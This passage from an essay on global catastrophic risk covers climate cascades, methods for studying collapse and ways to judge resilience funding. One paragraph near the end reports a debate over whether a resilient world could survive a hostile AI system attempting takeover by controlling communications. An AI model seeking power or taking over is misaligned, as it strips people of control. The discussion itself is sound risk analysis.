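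Halstead also argued that, by Futerman's reasoning, if climate change could set off a fatal cascade, so could bad monetary policy, antimicrobial resistance and many other problems. The total risk would then be so large that civilisation should already have collapsed. The arithmetic doesn't support that last step. Suppose that twenty problems each had a 1% chance per century of causing a global collapse. The total risk would be about 18% per century, and a closely connected world would still have a 92% chance of lasting its first 40 years. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence against risks of this size. Halstead's other point is harder to answer. If everything can set off a cascade, including AI and engineered diseases, then cascades alone are no reason to give climate change a higher priority.

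I think most of the dispute is about the models and the burden of proof, and less about the facts of warming. The most useful new evidence would come from models in which growth can fail, for example because several harvests fail together and governments ban exports. If such models matched past food crises, Futerman should worry less if they still showed the world recovering under severe warming, and Halstead should worry more if they showed lasting breakdowns.

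### What each method can find

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | How it could be shown wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | How likely a clearly defined event is | Dangers nobody thought to ask about | By comparing many short-term forecasts with what happened |
| Causal-loop diagrams | Ways in which problems feed each other | How strong each link is | By finding that a link is missing or works the other way |
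| Scenario exercises | Overlooked combinations and gaps in plans | How likely they are | By showing that a step is impossible, or that the supposed gap doesn't exist |
| Network models | How far a failure spreads and which parts matter most | Links that are not in the data, and people's responses | By comparing them with real blackouts or interruptions of trade |
| Historical databases | How often past societies failed, and under what conditions | Dangers without precedent | By testing the pattern on cases that the researchers had set aside |

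The forecasts that matter most here are hard to check. Futerman cited a group of skilled forecasters who saw a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary part of the cause of human extinction by 2100. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast of 1% and one of 0.001% will both look reasonable, and if it isn't, no one will be left to check. Researchers can test the same forecasters on nearer events, such as export bans in the next two years, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting extinction.

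In a causal-loop diagram, an arrow marked plus means that two things change in the same direction, and an arrow marked minus means that they change in opposite directions. The diagram can show that hunger and conflict make each other worse, but not by how much. Suppose that a harvest falls by 10%, and that the resulting conflict causes further losses. If each round does 30% as much damage as the one before, the total loss is 10% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14%. If each round does 80% as much, the total is 50%. The arrows are the same in both cases, so a diagram of a "death spiral" is not evidence that one would occur.

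Scenario exercises have a different weakness, because nobody can refute a detailed story by waiting when it has practically no chance of coming true exactly. Futerman, for example, planned to use an exercise called ParEvo, in which experts write branching stories about the future together, to see how different ways of governing solar geoengineering would cope with sudden shocks. Such stories are useful because they can expose weaknesses in those arrangements, which other people can then check.

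The methods are more useful together. An exercise in New Zealand might begin with the loss of all shipping. A diagram would show that less diesel means fewer deliveries and smaller harvests, since tractors need fuel too. A network model could estimate which towns would run short first. Officials could then compare the estimate with past fuel shortages, or ask farmers and transport companies what they could do with half their usual supply. These checks could disprove the claim that the country is vulnerable. Early-warning signals have a poor record, so they would not be a substitute for such checks.

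### Which measures help against which danger

| Pathway | Measures likely to help most | Measures likely to help little |
|---|---|---|
| One overwhelming event | Deflecting asteroids, controlling the most dangerous pathogens, keeping AI systems from seizing power | Plans for recovery, if nobody would survive |
| Slow decline | Restoring soils, training successors, keeping governments able to correct mistakes | Stopping one final shock |
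| Perfect storm | Food reserves, faster recovery, fewer shocks of every kind | Protection against one rare hazard |
| Last straw | Repairing damage that has already built up | Preventing one of many possible triggers |
| Cascade | Spare capacity, backup power, ways to disconnect failing parts | Making each part more efficient |

The split follows from the layers of defence. Reserves and quick recovery can keep lesser harms from combining, but people have to prevent or stop a hazard that could kill everyone even in a healthy world.

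Some measures serve both purposes. Reducing nuclear arsenals makes a huge war less destructive and also removes one of the most likely first blows in a longer series. Early detection of new diseases could stop an exceptional pathogen, or spare hospitals an ordinary epidemic while they are dealing with another crisis. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend looking for points where a small effort would have a large effect. Their example is access to computing power, which governments could use to regulate AI.

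People disagree about whether resilience would help against a hostile AI system. One commenter on Futerman's talk argued that an AI system would have to guess and could not fully test its plan, so a peaceful and well-prepared world might survive an attack that would destroy a weakened one. Another replied that preparations for pandemics and nuclear war would make no real difference against an agent that was far more intelligent than people and controlled their communications. Both could be right about different systems, since resilience would matter most if the first AI system to attempt a takeover were barely capable of it.

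A measure that protects against one pathway to catastrophe can also make another more likely. Trade, for instance, can relieve a food shortage or spread it. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that any institution set up to manage the global system becomes part of it and could make things worse.

### Is resilience too vague to fund?

A funder can ask how many asteroids a telescope will find, but has no comparable way to measure how much resilience a grant will add. Arnscheidt and colleagues quote a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure and identity. This definition covers almost anything, from a grain store to a trusted government. An older definition, the size of the largest shock a system can take without tipping, is precise, but nobody can measure it for the world.

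Funders should specify what needs to keep working, after which shock, and for how long, rather than fund resilience in general. People can cost and test a goal like "keep every town in New Zealand supplied with food for a year without imported fuel", while "make New Zealand more resilient" is too vague to rank. Regulators already test banks this way, by asking whether their capital would cover the losses from a severe recession.

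Once a measure is this specific, a funder can compare it with targeted prevention. Let pᵢ be the existential risk from danger i, and dᵢ the share of that risk that the measure would remove. If the risks are small and don't overlap, then

benefit per dollar = (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …) ÷ cost

Suppose that an arms agreement and a food reserve cost the same (the numbers are invented).

| Danger | Existential risk | Share removed by the arms agreement | Share removed by the food reserve |
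|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war alone | 0.1% | 15% | 10% |
| Volcanic eruptions alone | 0.01% | 0% | 20% |
| Overlapping and unforeseen disasters | 0.05% | 0% | 10% |

Counting only the first two rows, the agreement removes more risk than the reserve, 0.015 percentage points against 0.012. With the third row included, the reserve removes 0.017 points, more than the agreement. The reserve has the advantage whenever the risk in the third row exceeds 0.03%. A list of separate hazards omits that row, so it may understate the value of resilience.

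But vagueness can also return in the third row. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 over the next century. If the reserve removed even a thousandth of that risk, it would beat the arms agreement, but supporters of almost any project could claim a general benefit that small. Many unforeseen dangers may have nothing to do with food. A funder should therefore give a project little credit for protection against unknown dangers unless it has passed tests against several known shocks that do different kinds of damage. A reserve that could feed a country through a volcanic winter, a pandemic and a year without imports has a fair chance of helping in a disaster that nobody has foreseen. A reserve that depends on lorries and imported diesel might fail the import test.
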